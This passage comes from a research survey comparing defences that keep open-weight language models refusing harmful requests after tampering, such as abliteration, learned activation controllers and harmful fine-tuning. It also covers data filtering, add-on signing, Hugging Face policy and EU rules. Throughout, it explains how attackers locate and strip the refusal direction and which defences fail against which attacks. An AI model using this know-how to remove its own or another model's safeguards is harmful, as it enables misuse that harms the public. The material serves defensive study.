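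TAR's effect on abliteration also depends on the model. On a Gemma model with about one billion parameters, TAR lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 76%, a much smaller reduction than on Llama.

The result depends even more on how the defence is tested. In a separate comparison, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and different BeaverTails requests. Abliteration succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 99% of the time without a defence, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR. In the main test, it had succeeded against the same model with TAR only 26% of the time.

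That comparison also included a fine-tuning attack, in which a tenth of the training examples were harmful. It succeeded 76.6% of the time without a defence, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. Abliteration succeeded more often in all three cases. SEAM's weak result even against fine-tuning is surprising, because its inventors had reported harmfulness scores below 10% after training on similar mixtures. However, they used a different model and trained the defence on different data.

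TAR therefore gave some protection against an attack it was not designed for. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 20 points, which few developers would accept for a model they want people to use.

### Small changes that reversed earlier claims

Claims that these defences were durable had already held up poorly against fine-tuning itself. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. They tested the version of TAR that suppresses dangerous knowledge, which had the strongest reported results.

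A later study used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for each run. The original study had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model. RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its original code had turned off the shuffling of training examples, so every run gave the same result. With shuffling on, the most successful runs of some attacks left the model almost as harmful as an attacked model without the defence.

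Other small changes had similar effects. An early version of the TAR model scored near 25% on the biosecurity questions in their usual format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any tampering. The later version fixed this, but became too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also brought back much of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. The data did not contain that knowledge, so the model must have retained it. RepNoise had the same problem, and 100 harmless examples undid much of its protection.

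Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR sometimes worked. In some attacks, the first few training steps were so large that they seemed to wreck the model, and attacks that avoided this instability consistently recovered the knowledge. If the instability is the main source of TAR's durability, it has no obvious bearing on abliteration, which involves no training steps. TAR's partial success in the later study would then need a separate explanation, such as lost ability or clearer separation of harmful requests.

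They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as manufacturers of safes do. One such rating means that an expert with common burglary tools would need more than 15 minutes to get in. By that standard, TAR and SEAM would be rated only against fine-tuning.

### Benchmarks that also change activations

A few test suites include attacks on activations. Che and colleagues used two such attacks, alongside fine-tuning, on 65 models trained to suppress dangerous biology knowledge. Fine-tuning was generally the strongest attack, and 16 steps or fewer undid every defence that had left the model useful. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. But the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original, and often struggled to write fluently.

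Their comparison of all 11 attacks is more relevant to controllers. When they looked for patterns in which models resisted which attacks, the largest one separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the rest, including both attacks on activations. A model's resistance to fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to its resistance to changes in activations.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and excluded attacks that reduced a model's general ability by more than a tenth. At least one attack raised the score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The only attack on internal representations had comparatively mild effects on models with seven or eight billion parameters, while the most effective form of fine-tuning averaged 0.84. The defence TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on a harder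 version of MMLU, against about 45% without the defence.

Attacks on activations look weak in *TamperBench*, but abliteration looks very strong in the study by Kuo and colleagues. *TamperBench* searches for a disturbance that produces harmful answers, while abliteration removes a direction already known to control refusal. A controller that pushes along the refusal direction is closer to abliteration in this respect, so the mild result in *TamperBench* offers little reassurance.

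*Deep Ignorance* (2025) also tests attacks on the activations of models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It tests up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on these models as well.

Other benchmarks don't test changes to activations either. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures a model throughout a fine-tuning attack instead of only before and after. At each checkpoint it multiplies the model's safety by its general capability, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and it adds up the results over the attack. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.15 gets only 0.135, so a defence can't score well by ruining the model. TAR came last of 11 models for this reason. The method could work equally well with a controller whose strength increases step by step, but the published tests use only fine-tuning.

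Developers may not be filling this gap themselves. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models thoroughly test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

### What this implies for a controller

None of these studies ran a learned controller on a model with TAR or SEAM, so any conclusion about controllers is an inference. SEAM's damage comes from changing the language model's weights. Training a controller uses gradients, but the designs from Hegazy and colleagues and from Hsu and colleagues kept those weights frozen, so it is fairly safe to infer that neither would trigger the damage.

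TAR's effect is harder to predict. If it makes gradients unstable, a controller trained through the model's answers might have the same problem, while one trained only to classify prompts would not, though nobody has tested this.

The best-of-96 results roughly indicate how much adapting to each request could add. This scoring picks the best of the 96 edits for each request after seeing all the answers, whereas a controller has to choose before the model answers. A controller limited to those 96 edits would therefore score at most 26% against TAR on BeaverTails, by the main test's judge. Real controllers have many more options, including different strengths for different tokens, so they could exceed that figure.

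A controller can't restore ability that a defence has destroyed. If TAR resists abliteration mainly because the model has become less capable, that loss would limit both the harm someone could do with a controller and the model's usefulness to everyone else. Kuo and colleagues propose the more direct remedy of simulating abliteration during the developer's training, as TAR does with fine-tuning.

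## Do defences against abliteration also cover learned controllers?

There is no direct evidence that they do. Several defences make abliteration much less effective, but none of the papers discussed below tested one against a learned controller. In the closest tests, the attacker changed a model's activations while it ran, along directions calculated beforehand, so these tests are indirect evidence about controllers.

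To abliterate a model, an attacker estimates the refusal direction, usually as a difference of averages, and then removes it from the weights. Some defences train the model to keep refusing after the removal. Others distort the estimate so that the attacker removes the wrong direction.

### Training refusals to survive

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, −1, 3) and the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0). Removing the direction leaves (0, −1, 3), and an ordinary model may then comply. A developer can remove the direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway, so it learns to refuse based on the other two numbers.

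ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), recalculates the refusal direction every few training steps. DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), calculates it once in advance. Its developers wanted a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. When they tried updating the direction during training, it became unstable and rarely met both conditions.

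Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which Kuo and colleagues proposed after breaking TAR and SEAM, simulates the whole attack at each training step. The developer abliterates a copy of the model in the way that most increases harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated copy would be less likely to give them.

On a Gemma model with about one billion parameters, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration's success rate fell only from 99% to 65%. ART made no difference there to a fine-tuning attack, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. With ART added to TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. This was the best balance in that comparison, but the model was still not safe.

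ReFAT trains a model to withstand the loss of one estimated refusal direction, but this didn't protect a model against an attacker who tried many weight edits. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a published version of Llama-3-8B with this defence. Removing the refusal direction while the model ran succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But an automated search over many weight edits succeeded 85.3% of the time, almost as often as without the defence (88.7%). The defended model also answered only 60.4% of harmless questions that sound harmful, down from 94.8%.

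### Refusals that explain themselves

Most models refuse in a few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that such uniform answers leave a concentrated signal in the activations, and that this makes refusal easy to find and remove. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, with a neutral overview of the topic and the ethical reason for declining. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers, then abliterated the fine-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

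| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | With longer refusals | With longer refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Abliteration reduced refusals by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by no more than about nine in the retrained ones. The retraining itself lowered scores on the MMLU exam questions by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliterating the retrained models lowered the scores of the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model by about five points each. This arguably favours the defence, since the attacker ends up with a worse model.

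Abu Shairah and colleagues think the longer refusals work by spreading the signal more widely. As evidence, they report that abliteration shrank the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations in the smallest model by 38% without the defence and by 13% with it. But this distance can't be the whole explanation. After abliteration, the original Llama-2-7B had a distance of 83 and refused 20.7% of requests, while the retrained version had a distance of only 61 and refused 92.7%.

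The study covers three fairly small models and one kind of attack. The overviews may also have a drawback, because a refusal that opens by describing how email spoofing works reveals more than a flat "no".

### Hiding refusal behind aliases

A developer can also disguise the signal that an attacker needs to find. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits a model's weights so that the activations that normally indicate refusal become small random vectors, called aliases. Further edits make later layers treat each alias as they would have treated the original signal. The developer has to do this before the first release, since an attacker with an earlier copy could abliterate that one.

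Truong measured refusal with a score, not a percentage, and higher scores mean more refusal. After abliteration, Llama-3-8B scored 5.7 without the aliases and 7.8 with them, a gain of about 2.2. Gemma-2-9B gained much more, 14.7, but only because it started at −16.0. It still ended at −1.3, far below its score of 7.1 before any attack, so it was refusing less than Llama despite the larger gain.

The cost followed the same pattern. Llama's score on school mathematics fell slightly, from 70.2% to 68.8%, while Gemma's dropped from 56.2% to 33.6%.

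Truong also tested AlphaSteer, the learned controller from Sheng and colleagues, as a rival defence. This is direct evidence about a learned controller, but one used to protect the model. AlphaSteer made no difference on Llama after abliteration. On Gemma it raised the score to 0.9, better than the aliases did, but cut the mathematics score to 16.8%.

### Adding a false signal

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger one, the decoy. Their edits make a few of the model's neurons write this vector into the residual stream when a request looks harmful. The decoy is at right angles to the refusal direction, so it shouldn't interfere with refusing, but it distorts the average that the attacker calculates.

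Suppose refusal accounts for the first of two numbers, and the average harmful activation exceeds the average harmless one by (3, 0). The attacker's estimate then matches the refusal direction exactly. If a decoy adds 12 to the second number on harmful requests, the difference becomes (3, 12), which mostly points along the decoy. For an attacker who removes a single direction, the paper proves this limit:

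overlap with refusal ≤ (refusal part of the difference) / (total length of the difference)

Here that is 3 / 12.4, or about 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match.

On Llama-3-8B, the defence cut the success rate of simple removal from 85.1% to 1.8%, and of the automated search from 88.7% to 18%. On five other model families, the average success rate of simple removal stayed below 10%. The edit takes about two minutes on one data-centre processor, compared with one to 15 hours for defences that need training, although developers may have to try several settings. Llama's MMLU score fell by 1.3 points.

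The limit holds for a fixed estimate, but an attacker can make a new estimate after each removal. When Muhamed and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of estimation and removal, the highest attack success rate was 65% with decoys, 60% with ReFAT and 58% with the best trained defence. The decoys in this test were more varied than those used for the 1.8% result. In one comparison, going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of simple removal from 10% to 27%. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to get both the 1.8% and the 65% results from the same model.

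*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a related defence that corrupts the activations at one layer and repairs them at the next. If the true activation is (2, −1, 3), the attacker might measure (0, −1, 3), while later layers receive something close to the original. In tests on four models, an automated search looked for the weight edit that left the fewest refusals without changing ordinary behaviour much. The lowest refusal rate it found averaged 16% across the original models and 72% across the defended ones.

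The result depends on how much change to ordinary behaviour the attacker will accept. With a much looser limit on that change, the defended models' average fell to 54%. With a tighter limit, the defence made one Qwen model refuse fewer requests after the attack, 78% instead of 97%. The paper tested only one way of estimating the direction, and its claims don't cover fine-tuning.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

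Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. For each request, they calculate how far the activation lies along the estimated refusal direction. They then compare the two groups of requests with a separability ratio:

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose two harmful requests have values of 5 and 7, and two harmless ones have values of 1 and 3. The means are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, so the ratio is 16 / 2 = 8. If training changes the values to 2 and 6 for the harmful requests and 1 and 5 for the harmless ones, the means are 4 and 3 and each variance is 4. The ratio drops to 1 / 8, and the groups overlap. Training can't lower the ratio just by scaling down all the activations, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

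At each training step, the method picks the harmful and harmless requests that are furthest apart and trains a small adapter to bring them together. Other loss terms preserve the model's original refusals and answers to harmless requests. The adapter also learns to refuse after an opening that sounds compliant.

In a small Llama model before training, a randomly chosen harmful request lay further along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. Another direction still separated harmful from harmless requests 99.9% of the time. Removing it produced hardly any harmful answers, which suggests that it reflects what a request is about but doesn't control whether the model refuses.

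### When a broken model looks safe

A judge that looks only for harm will score a model that produces gibberish as perfectly safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measured coherence (the share of answers that are well-formed text), directness (the share that address the question) and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests that the model refuses).

The researchers' example of low directness comes from a model with ART. When asked how to write a controversial headline for a blog, it replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" and "strong emotions" meant. On 500 harmful requests, the researchers found 163 evasive answers of this kind that a search for refusal phrases had missed. When pressed, the model never complied, and it repeated the same non-answer 159 times. Such a model is safe on those requests but not very useful on others.

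The benchmark combines the measures by multiplication:

score = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score kept

One defended Llama model had a harm score of 0.003, but it answered only 13.2% of harmless requests and kept 66% of its MMLU score. Its combined score was (1 − 0.003) × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the same model without the defence.

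The benchmark covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. The researchers trained every defence three times on each model and repeated most attacks with different random seeds. All the numbers in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better except for harm. The last column shows the worst result on any model for coherence, directness or willingness to answer harmless requests. The aliases have results for seven models.

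| Defence | Average harm | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack | Lowest quality on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Booster (against fine-tuning) | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
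| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The aliases show why the extra measures matter. They had the second-lowest harm but the lowest score against the average attack, because they badly damaged several models. ReFAT kept the models in good condition but left them slightly more harmful after attack than undefended ones. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight.

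INSEP's lead is large, but its inventors also designed the benchmark and the scoring. Some of their choices helped it:

- The other defences ran with their default settings. When the researchers tried 100 versions of several defences on one Qwen model, the best circuit-breaker version rose from 0.46 to 0.76 and the best alias version from 0.42 to 0.74. INSEP scored 0.86 on that model with its defaults.
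- INSEP trains against compliant openings, one of the five attacks. Leaving that attack out barely changed its average score, which was 0.79 against 0.54 for the runner-up.
- The attacker estimated the refusal direction from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. In a check on one small model with unrelated requests, the defence held.

A more thorough search for the direction weakened INSEP. On a small Llama model, the worst-case harm score under such a search was 0.33 with INSEP and 0.80 without a defence. A version of INSEP trained against the wider search lowered the score to 0.13. The decoys and *Bait-and-Recover* came out too late for the benchmark, so nobody has compared them with INSEP on equal terms.

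Fine-tuning was not part of the suite, but Brugere and colleagues ran a side test on one small Llama model. After 100 steps of harmful training, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.73 and the defended ones scored between 0.71 and 0.79, with INSEP at 0.72. In this test, defences against abliteration did not stop fine-tuning, which is the reverse of the gap seen with TAR and SEAM.

### Two broader defences

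Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers seem more likely to work against controllers, because neither depends on a single refusal direction. In latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for changes to the residual stream that make harmful answers more likely, and the model learns to behave well despite them. Circuit breakers train a model to divert the internal states that precede harmful output, so that it can't continue that output.

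Of these defences, latent adversarial training makes changes most like a controller's. However, it finds them by a search during training, whereas a controller is a separate trained module whose response depends on each input. Only a test could show whether this difference matters.

Results from simpler attacks give little reason for confidence that these defences cover learned controllers. When Muhamed and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training, removing the refusal direction at run time succeeded only 6.8% of the time, but the automated weight search succeeded 82.3% of the time. The model also answered only 20.8% of harmless questions that sound harmful, which means that much of its apparent safety came from over-refusal.

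Circuit breakers did better on that model and cost it little usefulness. Simple removal succeeded 1.1% of the time and the search 24%, but repeated removal succeeded 75% of the time. The protection also varied greatly between models. With circuit breakers in place, simple removal never succeeded on the Yi model, but it worked 65% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and 78% on Qwen3-8B.

### What researchers tested each defence against

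The table lists the attacks in each defence's own paper. For several older defences, it relies on the survey by Brugere and colleagues. "Prompt attacks" are attempts to get past refusals by wording alone.

| Defence | Attacks tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Removal of the refusal direction, prompt attacks | 3 |
| DeepRefusal | Removal of the refusal direction, prompt attacks, compliant openings | 4 |
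| ART | Abliteration, compliant openings, fine-tuning | 5 in the main survey |
| Longer refusals | Abliteration | 3 |
| Refusal aliases | Abliteration | 2 |
| Decoys | Single and repeated removal at run time, automated weight search, prompt attacks | 6 families, with 7 more models in a smaller test |
| *Bait-and-Recover* | Automated weight search | 4 |
| INSEP | Four weight edits, compliant openings, fine-tuning on one model | 8 |
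| Latent adversarial training | Prompt attacks, hidden triggers, recovery of removed knowledge | 3 |
| Circuit breakers | Prompt attacks, compliant openings, changes to internal representations | 2 |

The list includes no learned controllers. The decoy tests come closest, because some of them change activations while the model runs, but the attacker in those tests calculated the directions by subtraction and applied the same rule to every request. Circuit breakers were also tested against attacks on internal representations.

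Part of the reason is how researchers define the problem. Brugere and colleagues concentrate on attacks that produce an edited model, which people can copy and share. They mention a published method that uses a trained network to change activations at run time, but note that it doesn't produce a portable model. That focus makes sense for abliteration, but it leaves out anyone willing to run an extra component.

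Model size is another limitation. INSEP's largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Young found no consistent trend in resistance from one release to the next, so a result on a small or old model is weak evidence about a large new one.

Controllers won't necessarily defeat these defences. A controller needs some way to turn refusal off, and a defence that ties refusal closely to the model's general abilities might make that hard to do without ruining the answers. But most of these defences work by distorting one particular measurement, and a module that learns by trial and error may not depend on it. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes attacks that estimate a direction harder but doesn't rule out every attacker, and that they didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

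### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would attack the same models, with and without each defence, using a learned controller, a fixed vector and abliteration. Each attack should get the same amount of data and computation. Otherwise, the controller's success rate might only reflect how much effort went into the attack.

The main measure should be the share of new harmful requests that get a usable harmful answer, according to a judge that reads the whole reply. Tests should also report coherence, directness, over-refusal and general ability, as in INSEP's benchmark, with separate results for the controller switched on and off. Without these results, evaluators could mistake a controller that breaks the model for a defence that works.

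An evaluation of a defence should report what a single controller, chosen before the final test, achieves. The headline figures from Kuo and colleagues instead report the best of many attempts. Because training is partly random, several runs would be needed to show whether a defence works reliably. The evaluation should also record the time and skill needed to make a controller, since a defence that can't stop one might still be valuable if it multiplied them.

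The same test could check whether a defence harms legitimate tools. A defence that hides or falsifies the refusal direction might also cause errors in the safety monitors and controllers that rely on it. INSEP may be less of a problem, because a newly fitted monitor could use the other direction that still separates the two kinds of request. None of these papers measured the effect on monitors.

Researchers can publish such a test without giving anyone a working attack. *Bait-and-Recover* reports only aggregate figures and leaves out harmful answers and stripped models, and Brugere and colleagues released neither their defended nor their attacked models. Researchers could likewise withhold trained controllers and still tell developers which defences held.

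## What could limit harm if safeguards in the weights fail?

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is probably the most durable limit, because a controller can't bring out what the model never learned. This seems to work better for facts than for skills such as hacking. Platforms and laws can limit some harm after release, but they mostly affect people who share or sell altered models, not those who run private copies.

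### Why missing knowledge differs from refusal

A model that refuses a question may still have the answer in its weights, and steering it away from refusal can bring that answer out. If the training data never included the answer, such as the name of a certain village's mayor, a controller could make the model more willing to respond, but the model would have to guess and would probably give a plausible wrong name.

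Most controllers can supply little of the information a model lacks. The one from Hegazy and colleagues returns only 33 numbers for each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, far too few to convey a long technical procedure. A larger module that produces a new vector for every token can supply more, and someone could train it on the missing material. That would add knowledge much as fine-tuning does, so a model's resistance to fine-tuning is the better guide to how well it would resist such a module.

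### Training models without biothreat text

*Deep Ignorance* tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from all 550 billion tokens of text. The others learned from data in which other text replaced documents related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. A keyword list cleared about 91% of documents, and a small language model judged the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

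They measured the result with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general abilities hardly changed.

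When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore any of this material, though it quickly undid circuit breakers on an unfiltered model.

Ten thousand steps is still not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and anyone who can run an attack for that long can probably run it for longer. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The harmless stand-in datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

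*Deep Ignorance* also includes an attack on activations, which is closer to steering. The researchers searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on ordinary multiple-choice questions but not in the harder format. The researchers suspect the changes helped the model pick likely answers without giving it the knowledge. Because the changes didn't adapt to each question, the result is indirect evidence about controllers, but it fits the idea that steering can't supply missing facts.

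### Facts supplied in the prompt

A person can give a filtered model the missing facts by pasting them into the prompt. To measure this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the abstract.

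The researchers point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model. That is a fair reply for someone trained in the subject, but it is less reassuring for a novice, who might have the right document and still need a capable model to explain it and correct mistakes.

Filtering also does little to prevent some behaviours that a controller might produce. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Lying and promoting a brand seem to be such tendencies. A developer could hardly remove every lie and advertisement from the training data, and a model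 trained without them might be worse at recognising them.

A more precise filter might lose less useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens gave a better balance between removing unwanted abilities and keeping others than filtering whole documents. The method also resisted adversarial fine-tuning and worked better as models grew. That trend might reverse, however. The researchers warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters.

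### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to filter out a skill. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. The company traced this improvement to security-related text in the middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Before the open release, it removed security-related data from both stages but kept general coding tasks.

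The company then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of each program. The table combines the scores reported by Maier and by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3 |
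| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5 |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took away only about a sixth of the 57-point gain the new version would otherwise have made over Kimi K3.

This small drop is informative because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safety measure. It suggests that most of the model's hacking ability comes from general skill at coding and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. That doesn't fit well with the company's account of where the ability came from, since removing both sources left most of the gain. The filter may have missed some material. Kimi K3.1 Pro also builds on Kimi K3, so it may have kept security knowledge from earlier training that the removal didn't affect.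 In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the models weren't trained on the filtered text at any stage.

The test also gave the model much of the information it needed. Someone looking for a flaw in published source code can give the model that code, so gaps in the model's knowledge are less of an obstacle than they would be in biology.

An attacker could weaken this kind of limit further by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, six attempts instead of three would raise the released model's score to about 96% and the other version's to 99%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would probably close more slowly.

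Moonshot's stated principle is that an open release shouldn't extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It didn't aim to make the model harmless. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison of a model's abilities with and without the dangerous data. This would help outsiders judge a release, since they learn little from an announcement that a company removed such data unless it also reports how the removal affected the model's abilities.

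### Making add-ons safer to share

Stronger checks on downloads would help people who might unknowingly install a harmful controller.

Digital signatures are the simplest missing protection. Yan and colleagues audited eight steering libraries and found that none verifies them. To sign an add-on, the publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The library checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if anyone has altered it. Even if a dishonest publisher signs a harmful add-on, the signature makes it easier to link that publisher's files and block them together.

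Safe file formats could remove the risk of ordinary malware from controllers too, if libraries included a few approved controller designs and add-ons supplied only the parameters. Researchers with a new design would have to wait for approval or run their own code, but that restriction is reasonable for a library that strangers use to exchange files.

The company Protect AI already scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Detecting harmful steering requires other checks.

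A library could also limit how far an add-on pushes the activations. Suppose the residual stream is (2, −1, 3), with length about 3.74, and a controller adds (0.54, 0, −0.72), with length 0.9. The push is 24% of the original length. With a limit of 10%, the library would shrink it to about (0.22, 0, −0.30). But a safety controller may need a large push to make a model refuse. Nobody has shown that a controller that promotes a brand needs a larger one, so the limit might weaken both controllers equally.

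Recording when an add-on acts may be more useful than limiting it. A controller described as only strengthening refusals shouldn't need to push hard on questions about soft drinks. The library could log the size of every push and warn the user when an add-on acts on topics outside its description. This wouldn't catch a harmful push hidden among legitimate ones, but it would make the add-on from Yan and colleagues much easier to expose.

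### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face's ban on models designed for hacking depends heavily on how the site judges a model's purpose. Stokel-Walker explains that removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that someone designed it for attacks. The site took down a version of GLM-5.3 with "offensive cyber" in its name, but others with similar descriptions stayed up, including one whose creators say it has produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about the difference.

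If removal depends on a controller's description, its publisher can avoid removal by writing a blander one. The policy would be even harder to apply to a harmful controller with an honest-sounding label, because reviewers would have to run the controller to discover its purpose.

The policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The site can remove content and suspend accounts. A model without refusals could plausibly fall under this requirement, and so could a controller that suppresses refusals. Enforcing the requirement would let the site act on a model's likely effects instead of what its publisher calls it.

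Some publishers ask users to accept conditions before downloading an altered model. That may discourage a few people and leave a record of who agreed, but it can't control what anyone does with the files afterwards. Removing a popular model makes it harder for newcomers to find, though people who already downloaded it still have their copies.

### A European threshold based on computation

The European Union's AI Act gives legal duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification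 uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A controller comes nowhere near this. For the model with eight billion parameters in the earlier cost estimate, the threshold is:

(7.2 × 10²³) / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The table compares it with three ways of changing that model, using the same 10,000 short prompts as before.

| Change to the model | Operations | How far below the threshold |
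|---|---|---|
| Recording activations to train a controller | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 15 million times |
| Training an end-to-end gate for 100 passes | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 37,500 times |
| Fine-tuning all the weights for 100 passes | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 25,000 times |

Someone would have to train the model on about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold by fine-tuning. People who don't know how much computation the original model's training took can use a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower figure is about two million times the computation needed to record the activations.

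It is less clear whether a modification below the threshold can ever make someone a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that it can't, since it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and identifies these as changes above one third. But *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from another law firm, CMS, treats the figure as a rule of thumb and the significance of the change as the real test. On that reading, a regulator could argue that a small controller greatly increases a model's systemic risk by removing its refusals. The controller's maker could cite the FAQ in reply, and would probably have the stronger argument.

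Without the computation threshold, a small business that adapted a model to its own documents might take on duties meant for the companies that build models. But the threshold will nearly always miss the changes that matter most for misuse, because they are among those that need the least computation.

European regulators have more power over the original developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office could use such requests to ask how a model behaves when someone steers its activations. The developer's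 risk assessment would then cover controllers, although these rules do not apply to the person who later attaches one.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

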